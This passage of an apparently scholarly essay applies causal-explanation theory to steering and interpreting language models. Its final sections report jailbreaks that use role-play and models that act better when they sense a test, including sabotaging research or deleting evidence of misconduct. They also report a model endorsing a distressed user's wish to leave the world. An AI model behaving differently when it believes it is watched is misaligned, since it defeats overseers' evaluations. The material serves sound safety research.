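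The paper's own experiments concern models' explanations of their answers, not SAE features. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when Eftekharizadeh asked for an explanation, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice.

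In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly (R² of 0.95). Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry in all three runs. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second control direction using the same procedure but with the experts' choices shuffled, so it couldn't represent what the expert had said. Intervening on this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent evidence that the original direction controlled the concept was therefore due to the fitting procedure, which found directions the model was sensitive to whether or not the labels were correct.

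A control edit also needs to be about the same size as the edit being tested, and giving all directions the same length doesn't guarantee this. If an activation is (5, 1), removing its component along (1, 0) moves it by 5, while removing its component along (0, 1) moves it by 1. The one result in the study that passed its control came from a fourth model, where the edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh notes that this difference could explain the result.

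SAEs are trained without coffee labels, so we could shuffle labels only when choosing the feature. Or we could compare the feature with an unrelated one from the same layer that is active about as often and produces edits of about the same size. What we learn depends on the control. If a coffee feature outperforms a random direction, its effect isn't due merely to disturbing the model. Сomparing it with a feature for bridges tests whether any other feature would have the same effect, and if it outperforms a feature for tea, that is evidence that the effect is specific to coffee rather than hot drinks in general.

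The control must not represent coffee itself, which can be hard to ensure. Ronge and colleagues found five features in layer 18 whose labels refer to coffee, and chose ten terms to fit each label. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. If we used one of these features as a control for another, both might make the model talk about coffee, and we would wrongly reject a good label. Even very different directions can have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE features and lenses changed activations in almost perpendicular directions, including when both succeeded. Such results count against the claim that a feature is the only one that controls coffee, but not against the claim that it controls coffee.

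Eftekharizadeh takes a failed control test to show only that the causal claim is "not established", since the model may use the concept at another layer or in a form that the intervention missed.

### Stability: new text and a second dictionary

A feature that passes a test on one set of prompts may behave differently on another. One of the five features in layer 18, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues also found three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, that were all labelled "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects on the output. A label that holds for a feature in one layer may therefore not hold for a feature with the same label in another.

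Some instability is easy to describe. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that the model used to produce plural verbs, but only when other words separated the subject from the verb. We can add this condition to the feature's label and test the claim again on new sentences.

The dictionary can also change with the random seed that sets an SAE's starting values, even when the model and texts stay the same. To look for a feature in a second dictionary, we can compare its direction with every direction there and take the one with the largest cosine. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, roughly the numbers for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the best match would typically have a cosine of only about 0.06. A match of 0.9 is therefore strong evidence that both SAEs have learned the same direction.

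A weaker match is harder to interpret. Suppose the original feature points along (1, 0), and the second dictionary has features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each has a cosine of 0.8 with the original, but their sum points in the same direction as the original, so the second dictionary has split the feature without losing anything. Changing the size of a dictionary can also split a feature. Ronge and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a single San Francisco feature became two features in a larger dictionary and eleven in an even larger one. We should therefore also check whether a combination of features matches the original, and whether steering with that combination has the same effect.

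If the second dictionary was trained on different texts, we may learn even less from a missing feature. An SAE trained only on computer code may never learn a coffee feature, even if the model represents coffee stably.

A feature may recur across seeds even if the model has not learned the concept. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with its initial random weights and with its trained weights, and both sets of SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well. Some features may therefore recur because the same words keep occurring in the text. To test for this, we can look for the feature in an SAE trained on a randomly initialized copy of the model. If the feature is missing there but recurs across seeds in the trained model, it is more likely to reflect something the model has learned.

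### How many prompts are enough?

Even with a good control, a small sample can mislead. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the result of an intervention experiment as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If each result lies between 0 and 1, a simple and cautious margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

where n is the number of tests. Suppose coffee appears in 80 of 100 steered replies. The margin is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 66% to 94%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, we would need 738 tests.

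This formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people often look at the results after 50 prompts and continue if they aren't yet convincing, which gives them several chances to get a convincing result by luck. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest version is much wider, with a margin of 26 points after 100 tests. A more efficient version, which accounts for how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

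The method also lets researchers search for failures without distorting the average. Suppose very strong steering makes up 5% of the interventions a claim is about, but a researcher uses it in half of the tests because it often fails. Each result from very strong steering then gets a weight of 0.1 (0.05 divided by 0.5), and every other result gets a weight of 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5). The weighted average still estimates the average over the interventions the claim is about.

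Asiaee tested the method on a network for handwritten digits and on circuits in GPT-2 Small, where some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported. The same reasoning applies to SAE features. In AxBench, the final steering score for each concept is based on five instructions. For five tests of a score between 0 and 1, the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.61. We can use AxBench to compare methods across 500 concepts, but it provides very little evidence about any one feature.

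More prompts can't compensate for a missing control. In the earlier example, a million prompts would let us measure the 40-point effect very precisely, but 30 of those points would still be unrelated to coffee.

### Wrong labels and unreal features

In these studies, labels fail most often on selectivity, because the feature also affects things its label doesn't mention or because its effect has little to do with the concept. Range and stability rule out fewer labels, since many features have some range and a feature can be perfectly stable even if its label is wrong.

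A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and steering against it made the model write "casket" instead. The feature therefore fails the test of controlling coffee and nothing else, but its activations and effects fit together well if we take it to represent the letters "coff". Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on the photographic sense of "exposure", and steering against it removed the word from an answer about cameras. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that a supposed coffee feature sometimes represented beans. In all three cases, the failure is evidence that the label is wrong, rather than that the feature isn't real.

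Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. AxBench suggests that they are frequent, because choosing features by activation instead of by label greatly improved detection. Steering didn't improve, which suggests that correcting labels this way won't be enough for control.

We have more reason to doubt the feature itself if its effects never exceed those of matched controls and it doesn't reappear in other dictionaries, even as a combination of features. This isn't proof, because we may have tested the wrong concept. For instance, a feature labelled as referring to climate change was active on 97% of tokens. The label is clearly wrong, but the feature may do something useful that has no simple description.

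Relabelling a feature after every failure would make the claim about it untestable, so a new label should be tested on text that wasn't used to choose it. If the feature in layer 29 represents "coff", steering against it should also make the model avoid the word "coffer", provided that the tokenizer splits that word in the same way.

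## How the three dimensions conflict and combine

A cause that does well on one dimension can do badly on another. The table gives examples from biology and language models, and it uses range of influence and selectivity in place of specificity.

| Cause and effect | Does well on | Does badly on | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene's exact sequence, for the protein a cell makes | Range | Proportionality, because several codons can stand for one amino acid | Biology |
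| Smoking, for lung cancer | Stability | Selectivity, because smoking causes many other diseases | Biology |
| A genotype that produces a trait only between 15 and 18 °C | Proportionality, within that band | Stability | Woodward's illustration |
| A steering vector far longer than the activation, for the next token | Stability across prompts | Selectivity, because the prompt loses its influence | Result for models (Taimeskhanov and colleagues) |
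| A-PSR steering, for a concept in the text | Stability across languages | Selectivity | Experiment on models (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*) |
| A vector that turns refusal on or off in every format and does nothing else | Selectivity and stability | Range | Illustration |
| A dial whose four levels change places in another format | Range, within one format | Stability | Illustration, worked out below |

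Some of these combinations have a common cause. A very long steering vector overwhelms the prompt's influence, so it has nearly the same effect on every prompt but isn't selective.

### Trading detail for stability

Suppose an operator can steer how much technical detail a model gives in answers about chemistry. The operator uses four settings equally often, and the answers have four levels of detail. In prompt format A, each setting produces the level with the same number. Format B, which is equally common, swaps levels 1 and 2 and swaps levels 3 and 4, so setting 3 produces level 4 instead of level 3.

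Within either format, the setting determines the level, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If we pool the formats, each setting leaves two levels equally likely:

I(E;Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Now we group settings 1 and 2 as "low" and settings 3 and 4 as "high", and group the levels the same way. The levels only swap within these groups, so a low setting always produces a low level and a high setting always produces a high level.

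| Description | Formats | I(E;Ĉ) | H(E) | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four settings, four levels | Either one alone | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Four settings, four levels | Pooled | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.33 |
| Low or high setting, four levels | Pooled | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| Low or high setting, low or high level | Pooled, or either one alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

The coarser description loses no information when the data are pooled, and it holds without exception in both formats. A researcher with only the pooled data would have good reason to prefer it.

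An operator who knows the format loses control by learning only that high settings produce high levels. This operator could get any level in either format, for example by choosing setting 4 to get level 3 in format B, and that control is worth 2 bits instead of 1. The general rule doesn't show that this is possible. Neither do the pooled data, which look the same as data from a noisy dial on which setting 3 produces level 3 or 4 at random.

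The trade-off also depends on how common each format is. If 90% of prompts are in format A, the four-level description carries 1.53 bits of pooled information, while "low or high" still carries 1 bit. The four-level description is then more informative but no more stable. An operator who relies on it gets the chosen level 90% of the time, but would get it only half the time if the formats became equally common.

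### The grain of the cause depends on the grain of the effect

Suppose that low levels of detail are safe, high levels are unsafe, and nothing else about the answers matters. The four-setting dial then gives no more control than a switch between low and high. Both provide 1 bit and leave no uncertainty about safety. The dial has a PROP of only 0.5, like the exact shade of Sophie's tile. *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity* (Lüchinger 2022) gives a similar example, a light switch with three positions, two of which turn the light on. This switch controls the light completely, but no better than an ordinary one.

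The most stable grain can be the wrong one for the effect we care about. Suppose only level 4 is detailed enough to be dangerous. "Low or high" is still a perfectly stable description of how much detail the model gives, but it no longer separates safe answers from unsafe ones. A high setting produces level 3 or 4 with equal probability, so the description removes only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about safety. An operator who knows the format can safely use levels 1 to 3, but one who doesn't has to keep to the low settings and give up level 3.

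### Choosing detail by the decision at stake

In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo propose a general theory of such choices, in which people prefer simple descriptions, other things being equal, but accept more detail if the simple description would lose information they need. We can simplify a description by merging states of the cause or by leaving out a background variable. In both cases the loss is the drop in mutual information, as in their measure of stability. If we replace the four settings and the format with "low or high", the loss is 1 bit when E is the exact level and zero when E is only whether the level is low or high.

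However, a bit can be worth a great deal or nothing. To measure what information is worth to someone, Kinney and Lombrozo use a standard formula from decision theory:

value of O = Σ p(o) maxₐ E[u | a, o] − maxₐ E[u | a]

O is what the person can find out before acting, a is an action, and u is how good the result is for that person. The first term is the average result if the person learns O and then chooses the best action. The second is the best average result the person can get without learning O. The value of the lost information is the value of the detailed description minus the value of the simple one.

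In one of their experiments, for example, participants imagined stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines. Some medicines contained the ingredient Reptol and others Psylo, and each kind came in two types. Reptol Type 1 helped 85% or 98% of patients, depending on the version of the experiment, Reptol Type 2 helped 70%, and both Psylo types helped 1%. If the manager wants every medicine that helps at least half of patients, knowing the ingredient is enough, but if the threshold is 80%, the type matters too. If all four medicines are equally common, and a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, we can calculate how much knowing the type is worth. Someone who knows only the ingredient always decides correctly with the lower threshold but only 75% of the time with the higher one, so learning the type is worth nothing in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

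The 372 participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary for a colleague. With the lower threshold, they rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type 1 alone. With the higher threshold, they clearly preferred the claim about Type 1, especially when Type 1 helped 98% of patients. Another 408 people failed the comprehension checks, but the overall pattern was similar when Kinney and Lombrozo included them.

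This was the fourth of six experiments, which had 2,364 participants in all. The others tested different parts of the theory:

- In the first, which used the mushrooms, insects and rocks described earlier, 36% of participants strictly preferred the simple claim to the best detailed one when it lost no information. This fell to 10% when it lost 0.06 bits. The second experiment asked about the simple claim separately, and the share fell from 39% at no loss to 2% at 0.11 bits.
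- The third tested a rival theory, on which people prefer the claim whose cause makes the largest difference to the probability of the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo constructed cases in which the two theories made different predictions, and the ratings followed information loss.
- In the fifth, 400 people summarised in their own words what they had learned about the medicines or about training programmes. They distinguished between types more often when the type mattered to their decision. The amount of information at stake had no detectable effect.
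- In the sixth, 202 people bought a note card for use in a role-playing game. One card said only that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. When both cost the same, a large majority bought the detailed card. When it cost more, they often bought the simple one, especially if the remedies within each group were almost equally strong. A second version of this experiment confirmed the effect of price but not the effect of the information lost.

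People in these experiments preferred simplicity only weakly. Even when the simple claim left out no information, fewer than four in ten strictly preferred it, and most took the detailed card when it was free. The effect of the decision itself was clearer, since it appeared both in ratings and in people's own summaries.

In most of the comparisons, it made no detectable difference whether the simple claim merged states of the cause or left out a background variable. Kinney and Lombrozo take this as support for treating proportionality and stability as one thing. The distinction still matters for control, because an operator who has merged settings 3 and 4 can separate them again at any time but can't choose the format of users' prompts.

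### Does proportionality depend on our purposes?

Most of the definitions of proportionality discussed earlier don't mention people's goals. Whether Sophie treats scarlet and crimson alike, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Under these definitions, goals may explain which description people choose, but not which one is proportional.

The two views agree when a simpler description loses no information. Such a description serves every purpose that depends only on the effect, because it gives the effect the same probabilities as the detailed description does. If both types of Reptol helped 70% of patients, a manager would not need to know the type, whatever threshold they used. The purpose matters only when some information is lost, as when one type helps 70% of patients and the other 85%.

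Even measuring lost information in bits corresponds to a purpose. Kinney and Lombrozo prove that the value of the lost information equals the number of bits lost for someone whose only aim is to predict the probabilities of the effect, with rewards on a logarithmic scale. The same information may be worth a different amount to someone deciding which medicines to stock. Purposes also influence which effect we study, such as whether an answer is safe rather than how detailed it is. Once we have chosen an effect, how much detail is worth keeping still depends on our purposes, although which states have the same effect does not.

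### Are the dimensions measures of strength?

In *How Causal are Microbiomes*, Lynch, Parke and O'Malley (2019) used the three dimensions to judge the strength of claims that gut microbes cause obesity, anxiety and many other conditions. They concluded that many of these claims are weak or misleading.

They first applied the same standards to a famous success, the discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers. This causal claim met the standards surprisingly poorly. Most infections cause no symptoms and some ulcers form without the bacterium, so the relationship is far from one cause with one effect. It also isn't very stable, since only about 20% of infected people in Western countries develop an ulcer. Barry Marshall, one of the discoverers, drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer. Yet antibiotics that remove the bacterium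 cure ulcers, while earlier drugs that reduce stomach acid had at best controlled them.

This suggests that the result depends on which intervention we consider. Infecting a healthy person with the bacterium usually doesn't cause an ulcer. Removing it from a patient who has an ulcer often cures the ulcer, and a doctor needs only this second relationship to hold.

In a commentary on the paper, Gry Oftedal objected to using the three dimensions as criteria of strength. According to Lüchinger, one of her concerns was that they might conflict with effect size. We can construct such a conflict with steering vectors. Suppose one vector raises the refusal rate from 50% to 51% in each of ten equally common prompt formats, while another raises it from 10% to 90% in nine formats and has no effect in the tenth. The first is more stable, but its average effect is 1 percentage point, compared with 72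 for the second.

Lynch and colleagues could reply that they were assessing explanations, and that a large effect can have a poor explanation. Transplanting all of someone's gut microbes might change their weight considerably without showing which microbes were responsible. Claims about entire microbiomes raise this problem of proportionality, and in *Microbiome causality*, their response to the commentators, Lynch, Parke and O'Malley (2020) deny that emergent causation is at work between microbiomes and their hosts. Replying that they were assessing explanations is reasonable, but it means conceding that a low score needn't mean a weak cause.

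Lüchinger asks whether specificity already includes the size of the effect. For this he uses a measure of how much an explanation h changes our expectation of an event e:

ε = [p(h|e) − p(h|not e)] / [p(h|e) + p(h|not e)]

He compares a version of this for variables with the mutual information I(E;Ĉ), and concludes that the two don't always rise and fall together. The following invented steering vectors give an example. Steering is on half of the time, h means that steering is on, and e means that the model refuses.

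| Vector | Refusal rate, off → on | Difference | I(E;Ĉ) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% → 100% | 0.50 | 0.31 bits | 1.00 |
| Q | 10% → 90% | 0.80 | 0.53 bits | 0.80 |
| R | 0% → 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 bits | 0.36 |
| S | 45% → 60% | 0.15 | 0.02 bits | 0.15 |

Each column ranks the vectors differently. Q ranks first on difference and mutual information, but P ranks first on ε because, with P, an answer without a refusal proves that steering was off. S makes a larger difference than R but provides less information, because the model's refusals are nearly as hard to predict with steering as without it.

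Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, derives several measures of causal strength from different sets of plausible conditions and defends one of them, the simple difference that an intervention makes to the probability of the effect. This is a good measure of the size of an effect, but it can't replace stability, because two causes with the same average effect can differ greatly in how stable they are.

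### Perfect scores for a useless cause

Franklin-Hall objects, more fundamentally, that a cause can do very well on these standards and still explain almost nothing. As we saw, if a cause has to cover every way of producing the effect, we end up explaining Sophie's pecking by "red tile or tickling or food or electrical stimulation". Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could prevent this. At first it seems to, because this list depends on the conditions for every item on it and so is less stable than "red" alone. A red tile makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from her eyes are intact, while food may need moving air to carry its smell.

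But we can write these conditions into the cause. Its first state then includes every complete set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck ("a red tile with enough light and intact nerves, or food with moving air, or …"), and its second state is everything else. This cause covers every possibility, and it is proportional because each of its states goes with exactly one state of the effect. It is also as stable as a law of physics, because no background conditions remain that could upset the relationship. Yet we can't tell from it what actually made Sophie peck. The equivalent for a language model would be a list of every combination of prompt and activations that leads to a refusal.

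Selectivity gives us a partial reply that Franklin-Hall doesn't discuss. To move Sophie from the first state to the second, we could remove the tile, switch off the light or cut a nerve. These interventions have very different side effects, so the cause has no single degree of selectivity. A coarse but ordinary variable such as "red" has much less of this problem, since replacing a red tile with a green or blue one changes little else.

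This solution is incomplete because it leaves open where to draw the line. Franklin-Hall thinks we need a limit on which variables may count as causes. John Campbell proposes preferring variables that we can actually manipulate, but she objects that the best explanation would then depend on the tools we happen to have. This objection is serious if we want to know why a model refuses. It matters much less to an operator who wants to change what the model does, because the operator can only use causes that someone can set.

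### Can we combine them in one score?

Suppose we rate two vectors from 0 to 1. The first scores 0.9 for selectivity and 0.5 for stability, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.8, so both average 0.7. The first vector ranks higher, by 0.74 to 0.68, if selectivity gets 60% of the weight, but the second ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.66, if stability does. We can't determine the right weights from the vectors alone.

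The ratings aren't independent either. Mutual information measures range of influence and is also the numerator of PROP, so a score that added range of influence to PROP would count mutual information twice. Each rating also depends on a different choice: how often we use each setting, which behaviours we protect, which possibilities the description covers, and which circumstances we test. Two laboratories that chose differently could report different combined scores for the same vector even if they agreed on all the facts.

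We can compare two causes without weighting the dimensions if one cause is at least as good as the other on every dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise we need weights, and only a purpose can justify them. The steering score in AxBench has a clear purpose for combining its three ratings, because a reply that fails completely on one of them is useless even if it does well on the others. Such a score is defensible as a summary of performance on a particular task, but not as a general measure of causal strength.

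However, once we know the purpose well enough to choose the weights, we can often calculate directly how well a cause serves it. In the chemistry example, an operator who needs an exact level of detail succeeds half the time without knowing the format and every time when they know it. An operator who needs only a low or a high level always succeeds. Neither would learn anything more from a weighted sum of range, proportionality and stability. Separate ratings are more useful while the purpose is undecided, because an operator who has been satisfied with "low or high" can learn from them that exact levels will be unreliable unless the format is known.

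## Which dimension matters for safety-relevant control

Once we know what a cause will be used for, we can usually tell which of its weaknesses would do the most harm. The table compares four tasks in which developers steer models or read their activations. Researchers on these tasks don't describe them in Woodward's terms, so the entries are an interpretation.

| Task | Range | Selectivity | Proportionality | Stability | Costliest failure |
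|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress a dangerous behaviour | Two states are enough | Other safeguards must survive | The description must cover every form of the behaviour | The effect must hold for rare and hostile prompts | One dangerous answer gets through |
| Adjust a trait such as sycophancy | Several usable levels | Safety, honesty and skill must stay the same | The trait must not combine wanted and unwanted habits | The effect must hold in ordinary conversations | Another behaviour changes unnoticed |
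| Test a model by steering it | Two states are enough | Only the factor under test may change | The factor must be the one that matters in real use | The effect must hold in all the test scenarios | Developers draw the wrong conclusion about the model |
| Monitor a model's state | Different states must give different readings | No other state may give the same reading | The reading must separate the states that matter | The link must hold in all monitored conversations | The monitor misses a case or raises too many false alarms |

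### Suppressing a dangerous behaviour

Suppose a company wants to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. An on/off switch is enough, because the company has no use for intermediate settings. Selectivity matters more, since a steering vector that blocks these explanations but makes the model more willing to write malware replaces one danger with another. But even a vector without side effects is little use if it fails against the people who try hardest to get an answer.

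Let f(b) be the share of harmful requests that get a dangerous answer in circumstances b, and p(b) how common those circumstances are. A company can then set a limit on either of two quantities:

average failure = Σ p(b) f(b)
worst-case failure = the largest f(b) for any b

In an invented example, vector A lets through 1% of harmful requests of every kind. Vector B blocks all harmful requests except those in one obscure format, which make up 0.1% of the total and always succeed. B has a lower average failure rate (0.1% against 1%) but a far higher worst-case rate (100% against 1%). Someone who knows the format can defeat B at the first attempt, but would need about 100 attempts on average to defeat A if the attempts are independent, which gives the company a chance to notice.

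A literal worst-case standard is too strict, because any vector probably fails on some prompt. A more useful standard covers only the circumstances an attacker could find with a given amount of effort.

Showing that failures are rare also takes many tests. If a vector passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to prompts like the ones it tested.

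In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a method that aims to suppress harmful behaviour without disturbing other behaviour. They instructed three open models to play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle or a hive, and asked 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies. They then subtracted the average for all fully played roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour as a helpful assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its usual character.

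Many jailbreaks tell a model to play a character who would help with a crime. On 1,100 such prompts, the models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the harmful question. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced the rate, but ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which acts only when the activation is too far from that end:

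h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, a unit vector, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 3, capping moves an activation whose position along the axis is 1 up to 3, and leaves one at 5 unchanged.

The best settings capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence of selectivity, especially because τ was close to the assistant's average and the cap must therefore have moved many ordinary activations too. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so results on new ones might be somewhat worse.

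An average reduction of 60% is impressive, but it isn't enough to block dangerous answers. Even with the lowest starting success rate, 65.3%, about 26% of these jailbreaks would still work.

Rare failures can occur without an attacker. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that the models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognized the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. A test made up mostly of coding questions would have missed this drift.

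### Adjusting a trait: persona vectors

Sycophancy needs to be adjustable by degrees, because a model that contradicts every user is as useless an adviser as one that always agrees. The adjustment should also leave the model's other behavior unchanged, since a company that makes its model less flattering will probably not think to check whether it has become more willing to help with crimes. Occasional failures matter less here, because one flattering answer rarely does lasting damage.

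In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a general method for such adjustments. They start from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts), and find a corresponding direction in activation space. Their procedure resembles the one Lu and colleagues used for roles. They use system prompts to bring out the trait, have another model check that the replies show it, and compute the vector as the difference between the average activations with and without the trait.

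To steer during use, a developer subtracts the vector from the activations while the model writes. To steer during training, which Chen and colleagues call "preventative steering", the developer adds the vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to encode it. The developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model.

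In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi recommended steering during training because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested its other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination and increased the steering coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89% to 100% of the time. The table gives this rate at a coefficient of 3 and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the models carried out.

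| Model | Trait | Trait shown at coefficient 3 | Harmful requests carried out, coefficient 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

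The models kept their general ability, as Chen and Arditi had found. Accuracy on MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the coefficient changed, and the text remained coherent. But the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on made-up facts weakens refusal and that steering partly prevents this. If so, some of the improvement in refusal comes from preventing that damage. Reduced hallucination still doesn't explain the improvement, most of which had appeared by a coefficient of 1.25, when all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time.

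This side effect was welcome, but others might not be. When steered on sycophancy, Llama carried out slightly more harmful requests on HarmBench but complied with fewer unsafe prompts on XSTest. The larger Qwen model's compliance did not change on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. A company that ran only HarmBench would have concluded that steering had not affected this model's safety. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

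Increasing the vector's coefficient also doesn't always move behavior in the same direction. In Llama, the share of harmful requests carried out fell to 14.5% at a hallucination coefficient of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3. Steering during use reduced both traits to below 6% in every model, but Llama's coherence fell to 40% at the highest hallucination coefficient. We can't conclude that steering during use is stronger, because Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time. They also didn't run the safety benchmarks for steering during use, so their results don't show which method is more selective.

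Three other papers from 2026 bear on what a persona vector represents and how far it carries over:

- *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy by both praise and agreement. A company might want to stop its model from agreeing with false claims but keep its encouragement for nervous students. A vector for the combined trait is too coarse for this.
- *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these had 68% as much effect as a vector made specifically for sycophancy in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions. The paper leaves their effects on general ability untested, so we don't know which kind of vector is more selective.
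- *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered successive versions of a model during its training. For a vector representing evil, a coefficient of 0.5 made the earliest versions of the model Apertus incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 for those. They also retuned the coefficients for models that had received further training as assistants.

### Testing a model by steering it

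Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations where it could misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that the results may not apply to ordinary use if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it. Consistent with this, *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it didn't. But this is only a correlation, and the model may have mentioned a test more often in tasks where the danger was obvious.

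Steering tests whether the correlation is causal. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company's researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested. They used SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content, and four vectors derived from contrasting sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then measured how often the model took misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

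| Test | Replies that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Requests connected with financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

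In the tempting situations, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most either raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or didn't raise it. Ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misaligned actions, which suggests that the increase did not come only from disturbing the model. The random features are a weaker control for the four contrast vectors, because Anthropic didn't adjust those vectors to the same size. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of the model, which in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on its awareness of being tested.

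A second experiment had a less clear result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes steering at a quarter of the average size of the activations, roughly the strongest steering possible before the model's output became strange. In simulated conversations with an automated auditor, suppressing test awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but steering with random features had a similar, weaker effect. Rates of misaligned behaviour didn't change in two more specialised tests. In a third, about blackmail, they rose slightly with some of the vectors but not with random features.

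Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the same kinds of test, from simulated audits to questions on biology. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour.

We can divide the change in behaviour into two parts:

total effect = effect through test awareness + effect through everything else the vector changes

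Only the first part answers the question, and the random features can't show whether the vector also represents another relevant concept. Anthropic gives the example of a vector that averages a direction for test awareness with one for ethical behaviour. Suppressing it would make the model behave worse even if test awareness had no effect. Anthropic thinks its vector is unlikely to be such a mixture, because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's earlier study of feature steering found that such texts are a poor guide to a feature's effects.

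Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content may make a model misbehave more in tests because it becomes less alert to wrongdoing in general, rather than because it no longer suspects a test. Similarly, an employee who stops being suspicious is more likely to pay a forged invoice, but that doesn't show they had refused to pay forged invoices only because they thought their employer was testing them.

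To tell the two explanations apart, we can steer the model in situations that don't look like tests. If its behaviour still gets worse, the vector is probably acting in some other way. Anthropic's tests of deception and sycophancy come close to this. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely mentioned a test in them, yet several vectors made its behaviour worse. Others improved it, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. The model might also have represented the situations as tests without mentioning it, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

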